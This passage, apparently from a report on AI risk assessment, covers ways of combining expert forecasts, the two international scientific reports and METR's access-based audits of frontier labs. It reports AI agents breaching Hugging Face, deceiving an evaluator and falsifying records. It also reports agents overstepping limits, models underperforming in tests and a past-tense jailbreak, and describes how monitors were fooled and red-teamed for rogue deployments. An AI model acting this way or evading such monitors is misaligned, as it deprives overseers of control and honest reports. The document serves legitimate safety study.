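LEAP's question about smaller events allows a fairer comparison. Experts put the chance of such an event at 62%, and the chance that it happens by 2031, if it happens at all, at 25%. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance by 2031, though this is rough because the product of two medians need not be the median of the product. The MIT panel gave a higher figure, 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities alone, although its threshold was a million deaths instead of 50. Both studies used the same $100 billion threshold, so the MIT experts may have been thinking mainly of money,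 and they may also be more worried.

### Combining the answers

Suppose three members of a forum put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 40%. The simplest summary is the mean, which for *n* estimates is

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

and here comes to 15.3%. The median is the middle estimate, 5%. With an even number of estimates, it is the average of the middle two.

The geometric mean of odds takes a little more work. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*), so the three members' odds are about 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.667. The forum multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result back into a probability:

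*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), and then *p* = *O* / (1 + *O*)

The cube root of the product is about 0.0708, which corresponds to 6.6%.

None of these results is a mistake. The mean is correct if exactly one member understands the situation and each is equally likely to be that member, because the chance of catastrophe is then one third of 1% plus one third of 5% plus one third of 40%. The geometric mean of odds is more consistent when new evidence arrives. If a test result doubles everyone's odds, the combined estimate rises from 6.6% to 12.4%, whether the forum updates each member's answer before combining them or updates the combined figure directly. With the mean, updating first gives 22.9% and combining first gives 26.6%.

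The choice of formula also affects which members most influence the result. If the most optimistic member says 0.01% instead of 1%, the mean barely falls, to 15.0%, but the geometric mean of odds drops to 1.5%. If the most pessimistic member says 80% instead of 40%, the mean jumps to 28.7% and the geometric mean of odds rises to 11.4%. The median stays at 5% in both cases. An answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero whatever the other members said, so the forum would have to set a minimum above zero.

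Suppose a government has promised to act if the risk exceeds 10%. It would have to act if the forum reported the mean, but not if it reported the median or the geometric mean. A forum should therefore choose its formula before anyone answers, because members who choose it afterwards can choose the result. It should also publish the individual estimates beside the headline figure. The MIT team used means and has published its data, so other researchers can check how many of the 18 risks would stay above 10% under another formula.

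Sometimes no single figure is a useful summary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise with 22 people from two camps. The concerned camp put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical camp at 0.12%. The mean is about 10% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%, but neither reflects what either camp believes. A report would do better to give both camps' estimates and explain why they disagree.

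### Giving better forecasters more weight

All of these formulas treat every member equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method that gives more weight to people who have shown they can judge uncertainty. Each expert first answers scoring questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers or soon will, but the experts do not. For each quantity, such as the number of hospitals that reported a cyberattack last month, the expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The true number should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value 50% of the time, and below the high value 95% of the time.

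The calibration score, *C*, measures how well the expert's results fit that pattern. If *s* is the share of true answers that fell in each of the four ranges, and *p* is the share that should have, the organisers calculate

*D* = sum of *s* × ln(*s* / *p*) over the four ranges

For *N* questions, *C* is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It is approximately the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2*ND*.

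With 20 questions, the ideal pattern is 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert whose pattern is 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. An expert whose ranges are much too narrow, with a pattern of 5, 5, 5 and 5, scores about 0.00014.

Good calibration is not enough, because an expert could achieve it with ranges too wide to be of any use. The method therefore also gives an information score, *K*, which is higher the more the expert's answers narrow down the possibilities compared with a flat spread over the whole plausible range. An expert's weight is

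*w* = *C* × *K*

divided by the total for all experts so that the weights add up to one. Experts whose calibration falls below a chosen cutoff get no weight. In the example, even if the second expert's answers are twice as informative, the first still gets more than 99.9% of the weight.

The forum then takes a weighted average. If the members who said 1%, 5% and 40% earned weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the combined estimate would be 6.5%. If the weights were in reverse order, it would be 22.1%.

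Performance weighting works fairly well on questions that researchers can check. *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 professional studies, using 80% of the scoring questions in each study to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, since the performance-weighted answers were somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones. Cooke was testing his own method, and the test questions came from the same sets as the questions that determined the weights.

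For AI, it is hard to find scoring questions that resemble the real one. A member who accurately predicts next quarter's hospital outages has shown knowledge of hospitals and some skill with uncertainty, but this may be weak evidence that their estimate of the chance that AI kills a million people is accurate. Neither the MIT averages nor LEAP's medians use performance weights. LEAP instead reports superforecasters' estimates separately, which is simpler and lets readers decide how much a good record should count. A forum could use Cooke's weights for estimates about the coming year and equal weights for rare disasters.

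### Who answers, and what they think the question means

People who worry about AI have more reason to study its risks and to answer surveys about them. The MIT team acknowledges that its volunteers may be more concerned than other experts, and that each rated only the risks they knew best, which may be the ones that trouble them most. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the specialists had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The specialists may still be right, since their worry may come from what they learned by studying the danger. But a forum can at least invite specialists who doubt that the danger is large, and publish each group's results separately.

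Even careful experts can interpret the same question differently without noticing. In the supplement by Saeri and colleagues, one member of the MIT panel described a formula for estimating kidney function that makes some patients look healthier than they are, so they wait longer for a transplant and more of them die. The alternative may be an expensive blood test that their insurance does not cover. The panel member asked whether an expert should count all the deaths that follow from the formula or only those that the alternative would have prevented. Vasco Grilo raised a related question in reply to Slattery (2026), in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, about whether experts would have given similar probabilities for harm from all sources. If so, AI may not have increased the danger at all, but only become involved in activities that were already dangerous.

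The $100 billion threshold has the same problem. MIT asked experts how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years", without saying whether the loss had to come from one event. According to LEAP's report, victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion. Much of this crime may not involve AI, but an expert who adds up AI-assisted fraud over five years can reach a "catastrophe" without any disaster. An expert who imagines a single attack on the power grid will give a much lower probability.

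Wording matters even more when people have no firm opinion. In one test connected with the 2022 tournament, the public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one phrasing and 1 in 15 million with another.

Researchers can also misread their own question. An early LEAP survey by the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the closest match to reality. The institute first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. However, someone can be sure that 30% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario without giving that scenario a 30% chance. *Introducing LEAP* now carries a correction, added after criticism from readers.

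To fix most of these problems, a few people outside the panel should answer the questions aloud before the first round and explain what they take each one to mean. MIT did this with six experts, who pointed out that its original threshold for financial catastrophe, $10 billion, was too low. MIT raised the threshold to $100 billion, but "severe" losses still stop at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to neither level.

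### Pressure within the group

Unlike Delphi panellists, the members of a thematic forum meet regularly, perhaps for years. They learn who has the most experience, who controls research money and who dislikes being contradicted. A junior member who thinks the risk is 1% may say 10% after a famous colleague has said 20%.

Anonymous rounds reduce this pressure. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, reviewed experiments that compared the Delphi method with ordinary group discussion. Delphi groups were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Many experiments of this kind used students and general-knowledge questions, so the result may not fully apply to AI specialists. Even when answers are anonymous, a member who sees that most are near 10% may move towards them without having learned anything new.

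Meetings are still useful because people can question each other's assumptions faster in person than in writing. The imagined cyber forum already collects private estimates before its members talk. It could also keep the estimates anonymous during the meeting and collect a second private set afterwards. If everyone moves towards the middle but nobody can name the argument that persuaded them, the editors should be suspicious of the agreement.

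### Forecasts that nobody can check in time

The most serious objection to expert risk estimates is that they are hard to test for the worst outcomes. Suppose one expert gives a 0.3% chance of catastrophe by 2030, another gives 10%, and no catastrophe happens. The first expert thought this outcome 99.7% likely and the second thought it 90% likely, so the evidence favours the first by a factor of only 1.1. Waiting until 2030 would therefore barely help anyone decide whom to believe. Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to test, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened.

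AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not base policy on experts' estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can justify their estimates with records of similar accidents, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from the laws of physics. Estimates of extinction caused by AI have no similar past events or reliable theory to support them. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and an expert's guess is not an explanation, even when it is expressed as a percentage. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called 10% "not unreasonable" while adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

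Defenders of elicitation reply that governments have to decide anyway. An official who delays a safety rule has in effect judged the risk to be small, and a stated probability at least lets others challenge that judgement. Written reasons also show where people disagree. In LEAP's latest survey, for example, forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into action before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, which is a question a forum can investigate.

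Forecasters can also check estimates of smaller harms. Harford points out that people can observe the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, and that such losses may tell us something about larger risks. The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* limits its criticism to existential risk, and its co-writer Arvind Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable.

The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. A forum can forecast cybercrime losses or hospital shutdowns, publish its forecasting record each year and earn some trust. For the rarest disasters, it can report the range of estimates and the reasons behind them, but it should not present the average estimate as a measurement.

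AI models can now provide a second set of risk estimates cheaply. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting ability. In September the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard that uses the unweighted median of four leading models' estimates. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of humanity is 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050, compared with 0.3% and 2% from LEAP's experts.

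The models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired or dropping out. But Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how far the models' skill extends beyond traditional forecasting questions, such as to predicting what would happen if a government adopted a certain policy. Using the models also poses a problem for an independent forum, because OpenAI or Anthropic made all four of those on the dashboard at its launch.

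## The two international reports written by scientists

Surveys and Delphi studies collect experts' beliefs about the future, while two international bodies of scientists now review published research on AI. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a British summit. The other is a United Nations panel that published its first report in July 2026. Neither can enter a company or demand its documents, so a thematic forum that worked only from published evidence would resemble them closely.

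### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared body of evidence on general-purpose AI. As host, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, to chair the work. The report's first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

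More than 30 people write the text, led by Bengio and two lead writers. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior researchers, civil-society groups, companies and an advisory panel that governments nominate. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The writers consider all comments but adopt only those they find appropriate, so no reviewer can veto a sentence. Bengio has final responsibility.

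Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN nominated members of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report*. The countries include China but not the United States. Members give technical feedback and do not endorse any policy. The UK government's membership notice says they will also promote the findings in their own countries. Governments therefore have someone at home who can explain the report, but they do not control its content.

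The secretariat has nine people at Britain's AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the secretariat until the countries involved found a suitable long-term home for it. The second edition still came from the British secretariat.

The report makes no policy recommendations. Its writers can state that most companies manage risk voluntarily and that their safety frameworks differ, but cannot recommend that governments make the frameworks compulsory. This makes it easier for countries with very different AI policies to support the same report. It also means that officials who read its 220 pages must still work out what to do.

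In October 2025 the team began publishing shorter updates between editions. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* quotes their explanation that AI was moving "far too fast for a single annual report". A second update, on risk management, followed in November. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* reports that the number of companies with risk-management frameworks had more than doubled that year, though nobody knew how well they worked.

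### What the 2026 edition found about assessment itself

Bengio and colleagues explain that AI risk is hard to assess, partly for scientific reasons. Developers train a language model to predict the next word, which only partly matches their aim of giving people accurate and helpful answers. They often cannot trace how an input led to a particular output. Makers of other safety-critical systems often have to meet a numerical reliability standard, but AI developers cannot yet give robust reliability figures.

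Testing has limited value, partly because models can get multiple-choice questions right through shortcuts. In one study, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm. The models' rate of errors, such as supporting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. If a model originally made such errors in 10 of every 100 answers, its warm version would make them in 20 to 40, and a hospital that compared only the benchmark scores would see almost no difference.

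Other researchers got past a model's safety training simply by rewording a harmful request in the past tense. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, and in some experiments they performed worse in tests than elsewhere. A test that finds no problems is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

Companies also keep much of the evidence to themselves, including what data they used, what went wrong during development and how their unreleased models perform. Outsiders cannot check this by training a similar model, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and at this rate the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

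Competition makes the problem worse because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Bengio and colleagues add that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model.

Better access would solve only some of these problems. An assessor who could read every document at a company would learn about its training data and unreleased models, but still could not predict how often a new model will fail once millions of people use it. A forum's reports should distinguish between information that companies have not disclosed and risks that no existing test can measure, because a law requiring disclosure would address only the first.

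### The UN panel

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms. They write a yearly report summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and can add shorter briefs on particular themes. They may inform policy but not prescribe it. The resolution excludes military AI from the panel's scope.

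States adopted the resolution by consensus, but they voted on the panel's members. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Desmarais reports in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* that the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote. The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and, according to the Inquirer, also complained of the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen it.

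The UN answers the first complaint by pointing out that the panel cannot make or enforce rules. On the second, Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The UN has also published its selection criteria, which include expertise, geography and gender balance. Neither fact explains why these 40 people were chosen over the others, so the American complaint has some merit, although two Americans sit on the panel.

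The members first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has a chapter on each of seven domains:

- AI science and its direction
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
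- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management and governance

These themes are broader than those of a forum on risk. Most chapters cover benefits as well as dangers, and security shares a chapter with the environment. The members also list areas where they cannot yet draw confident conclusions. For example, they know that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but not how much this raises the chance of a deliberate pandemic. They consider military misuse of chemical and biological agents outside their mandate. A forum on biological weapons would find that boundary awkward, because the same laboratory instructions could help an army or a private group.

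The panel planned briefs on the environment, child safety and governance, but first published one, on September 21, about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems. ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026) reports the panel's finding that the agents worked together over several days to deceive an evaluator and hide what they had done. The agents had identified the actions as unauthorised in their written reasoning.

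In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current AI systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, by which they meant AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way for people to regain it. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* gives the UN panel's looser definition, under which it is enough that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. People eventually stopped the attack on Hugging Face, so it fits the UN definition much better than the earlier one. Because the definitions differ, it is hard to tell from the two documents how much the danger grew between February and September. A forum that wants to compare one year with the next should define its terms in the first year and keep to them.

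### Compared with the climate panel

The best-known body of this kind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The two AI reports work quite differently from its own.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final say over the text | Chair and writers | The 40 members | Governments, for the summary |
| Time to produce | About a year between editions | About three months for the preliminary report | Five to seven years for a full cycle |
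| Expressing uncertainty | Mostly ordinary words, with some forecasts | Mostly ordinary words | Scales with defined terms |
| Conflicts of interest | Contributors' affiliations published | Disclosure required, but no declarations in the report | Confidential disclosure to a standing committee |

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes the summaries hard for them to dismiss later, but AI changes too quickly for the IPCC's multi-year schedule. If the length of hacking task that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI has estimated, it would grow about 7,000-fold in five years. The trend probably won't last that long, but even a much slower one would make a five-year-old chapter on cyberattacks useless. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by comparison, came out about two months after its cutoff for evidence.

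The 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper expected a UN process to be the slow one. The UN panel has been faster than that, mainly because governments do not negotiate its text. It published its brief on Hugging Face about two months after the July breach.

A drawback of having scientists write the reports is that governments have less stake in the findings. This matters most with the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. It voted against the UN panel's members and has no nominee among the advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Giving governments a veto over the text might not have helped, because an American government hostile to the project could have used it to weaken or delay the report.

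A forum could use the IPCC's language for uncertainty without being as slow as the IPCC. IPCC authors rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, depending on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. When they can also estimate a probability, they use words with fixed meanings. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%.

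The UN panel writes that the gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A forecaster who puts the chance at 0.3% and one who puts it at 21% could both write "may". Tucker and colleagues, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, have asked the panel to adopt calibrated language. Where the panel's members could not honestly give a probability, they could still state their confidence, which requires only a judgement of the evidence.

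The rules on conflicts of interest became stricter as states negotiated the UN resolution. A June draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests. The final text requires disclosure at nomination and throughout a member's term. Members also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source.

Tucker and colleagues reply that the public cannot see the declarations and that the panel does not explain how it deals with conflicts. Suppose a member owns shares in an AI company and drafts the passage on that company's safety record. The UN would know about the shares, but readers would not, and no published procedure would require the member to hand the passage to someone else. The IPCC also keeps its disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable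 database. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish its declarations this way too and to set up a committee with rules on when a member must step aside.

The International AI Safety Report lists its contributors' employers, which at least lets readers look for possible conflicts of interest. One writer, for example, works at Apollo Research, which has an assessment agreement with OpenAI. The list does not show whether any contributor owns shares in an AI company.

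### Money, members and evidence

Both reports depend on governments for money and staff. Britain pays for its secretariat through an institute that also tests frontier models, so the institute's own work is part of the evidence that the writers have to judge. The UN panel relies on voluntary contributions. It thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which Tucker and colleagues describe as a private fund rooted in technology wealth. They object that the panel does not say how much each donor gave or on what conditions, though they stress that this is no evidence of undue influence. Pooling the money would make it harder for a donor to link its gift to a particular brief. (Omidyar has also funded Tech Policy Press, which published their criticism, and one of them served on the UN body that proposed the panel.)

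AI companies do not choose who writes either report, so these bodies are more independent than the teams whose members OpenAI approves. However, the UN resolution bars only UN employees from the panel, and the United Nations' *Panel Members* shows that some members have a private-sector background. The limit of two members from any one affiliation would allow two employees of the same AI company to serve together. Morse and colleagues had proposed keeping company employees off the main committee.

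Access to evidence is the greatest weakness of both reports. They mainly summarise existing research, and much of the research on frontier models comes from the companies that make them. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of themselves, then bases many of its own claims on benchmark scores and similar evidence from developers or groups close to them. The objection is fair, but leaving out company research would remove much of what anyone knows about the newest models. Bengio and colleagues partly address the problem by putting an asterisk beside many references from AI companies, such as those for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A forum could do this with little effort. It could also say which of its conclusions would change if the company evidence were wrong.

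Both groups of authors have far more freedom over what they publish. Bengio's writers had full discretion. Tucker and colleagues wondered whether states could filter the UN panel's findings, but the United Nations' *FAQ* says that the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The staff who help with editing answer to the panel on content. These arrangements address most of the worry about censorship but leave some doubt about whether the panel's agenda is independent. The UN office that coordinates the secretariat has its own policy aims, and the panel says it is ready to take on tasks set by member states. Its main report must also be ready for a yearly meeting of governments, even if the evidence is not ready by then.

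### What the reports leave out

The 2025 International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly because the UN panel was going to look at AI's broader effects. This division of labour is sensible if the UN panel does examine those effects.

Tucker and colleagues think it has not. They say the preliminary report gives most prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and much less attention to the inequalities and everyday harms of existing systems. The chapter lengths do not support this. The two chapters on human rights, information, culture and child safety fill about five pages together, while the one on security, systems and the environment fills about three. The complaint applies better to the panel's choice of loss of control for its first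 brief, although a breach by real AI agents that summer was a good reason for that choice. Tucker and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say the panel should explain how it ranks its topics, because readers could then judge the ranking themselves.

They also accuse the panel of understating disagreement. The text represents a "broad consensus", and the panel does not expect every member to endorse every point. The report does not show which points divided the members or how many dissented. The panel had three months to write it and may not have had time to record this. It will not have that excuse for the 2027 report, and the Delphi study at MIT shows that researchers can publish a range of opinion alongside the average.

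### Yoshua Bengio's two roles

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, co-chairs the UN panel. Two other members of the panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and the panel cites that report as a source. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent ones.

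Bengio also campaigns. Two days after the panel published its brief on Hugging Face, he spoke to the UN Security Council. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he accuses AI companies of offering "no convincing technical solutions" to the catastrophic risks they admit. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reports that he wants companies to stop developing ever more capable AI. He is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit trying to build a safer kind of AI, so he has a professional interest in the view that current methods are dangerous.

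None of this shows that he has distorted either report. He distinguishes his own opinions from his work as chair, and neither report may tell governments what to do. The International AI Safety Report also involves people who disagree with him. Sayash Kapoor helped to write it and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, and together they write *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that criticises estimates of extinction risk. Still, a sceptical government can easily dismiss two reports led by the same well-known campaigner. A forum could avoid this by limiting its chair's term and not choosing someone who leads a similar body.

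### The next editions

The United Nations (2026) expects the panel to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. The first two International AI Safety Reports came out in January 2025 and February 2026, but Bengio's team seems not to have announced a third by early December 2026.

The UN panel's future is also uncertain. All 40 members started their terms on the same day and will finish on February 11, 2029, according to Minkara (2026), so the panel could lose all its experience at once unless the UN reappoints some of them. In 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether the panel should continue in its present form. The panel must publish its first full report that same year, and some governments that dislike the findings will have a vote in the Assembly's decision.

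## Assessing AI companies from the inside

The scientists behind the two international reports cannot examine the models that AI companies keep for their own use. Outsiders need a company's permission to do so, which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave to the non-profit METR in early 2026. METR's resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, drew on more non-public information than outside evaluators had previously received.

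### How METR assessed four companies at once

METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. For instance, an agent that a company uses to write code might secretly run copies of itself on the company's computers. This can happen before the company releases the model, so an assessment timed to the release can come too late. METR therefore examined how each company used AI from February 16 to March 16. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this approach as much more promising for such risks than the usual assessment of a single model at its release.

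Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw *chains of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. According to Charnock and colleagues, the companies also answered METR's detailed questionnaire about what their models could do, how staff used them and how the company monitored them. The answers contained information missing from public documents.

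METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report from the approved facts, its own tests and published research. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response. They had no right to approve or block the report or its conclusion about the industry, although some companies had that right under earlier agreements.

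### Means, motive and opportunity

METR organised its evidence as a detective might, under means, motive and opportunity.

*Means* covered the harmful actions that agents could carry out. METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. According to the *Progress Report*, agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. One benchmark required them to rebuild complex programs without seeing the original code. Agents did much worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

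*Motive* covered whether agents might attempt something harmful. METR collected incidents from company publications, private company reports and its own tests, and rated how far each agent had exceeded its instructions and how much it had hidden. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios.

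*Opportunity* covered whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. The most advanced models still needed to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so monitors could look for warning signs in that text. Real monitoring systems had caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied, and METR found that they could be disabled or fooled.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

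The three headings show what the companies' safety depended on. In early 2026 it depended heavily on the agents' limited means, because the agents were already behaving badly and the monitoring was uneven. A forum on loss of control could revise the findings under one heading when new evidence arrived, without changing the others. In July, for example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face experimented with falsifying records of their own actions, which would have been a reason to revisit the finding about stealth. The forum would also have to replace "plausibly" with a number.

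### The terms METR accepted

METR acknowledges that it did not design this pilot to hold companies firmly to account. Any company could leave without public notice before it approved the use of its information. Four companies appear in the report, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and left. If companies with weak safeguards were more likely to leave, the report would make the industry look safer than it was.

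Each company could also remove or anonymise its own non-public information. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some details that supported its main claims were removed without any note.

METR depends on good relations with the companies and says this affected its choices, though it stands by its conclusions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. For example, it reported that monitoring systems varied in quality but tried to avoid revealing whose was worst, which readers would naturally want to know.

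METR criticises its partners in public. Eleven days before the Frontier Risk Report came out, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR found that the section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. This public criticism makes it less likely that METR suppressed a serious finding in May, although outsiders cannot check what it left out.

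METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026, but as of December 5 its website listed no second Frontier Risk Report. It did list an assessment of Anthropic alone, published a month earlier, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, with access to data about training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that roughly 80% of the acceleration came from using AI.

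In informal polls, some employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR gave these estimates very little weight because people had put little effort into them and because one person's gain in speed does not carry over to the whole company.

Access allowed METR to compare the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August, which no outsider could have done. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public version understated how much progress was accelerating.

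The drawback was that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. He accepts that they make the work harder to check, but says that revealing what drives the acceleration would help other companies go faster and so increase the danger. This concern is reasonable, but it also means that the public is likely to see the least of the best explanations of the acceleration.

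### One assessor at Anthropic for three weeks

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company with access like an employee's. According to Charnock and colleagues, the first one at a frontier developer took place at Anthropic in March 2026. David Rein, a member of METR's staff, spent three weeks testing some of the systems that monitor and restrain Anthropic's internal agents (METR, 2026). An Anthropic employee initiated the collaboration. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, Rein's task was to imagine he was an evil version of Anthropic's model, Claude, and work out how to start a rogue deployment without getting caught. Anthropic gave him substantial access to its systems, and its staff answered his questions.

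Rein found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Anthropic fixed one within a day and has since fixed others. METR says none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

He concluded that the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but that it was much less likely to catch any particular attack. As a hypothetical example, monitors that caught one attack in five would have an 89% chance of catching at least one attack out of ten, but on average eight of the ten would get through. One undetected attack might cause serious harm or make the next attack easier.

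Rein also tested whether Anthropic's models could have done what he did. He assembled 16 good ideas and 16 bad ones for getting around the company's controls, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A human researcher who worked on such controls scored about 90% on a random 12 of the ideas. The weaknesses were real, but the models of March 2026 were poorly equipped to exploit them. Rein warned that much of his confidence in the monitoring depended on the models not knowing how it worked.

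Using a human tester overstates the danger in one respect. Rein could plan in private, while an agent does much of its planning in text that monitors can read. According to the *Progress Report*, monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes.

One person looked at only part of the monitoring, and Charnock and colleagues point out that the published account does not mention any test of what happens after a monitor raises an alarm. Rein's 26-page report went to Anthropic, and only some of his colleagues at METR saw even a redacted copy, so few people could check his judgement. METR did later publish the main findings in the Frontier Risk Report.

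### Three investigators at OpenAI for six days

The second embedded assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to analyse what its agents had done. Their 91-page analysis came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report.

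METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the work went. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back for two more visits of two days each. The extra time allowed them to correct at least one misunderstanding. The agents' messages often contained the word "PHASEONE", which the investigators took to be a stage of some joint project. They didn't learn until the third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one directing much of the others' work. OpenAI also gave them a fuller set of records on that visit, because they had pointed out gaps in the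 records in their second draft.

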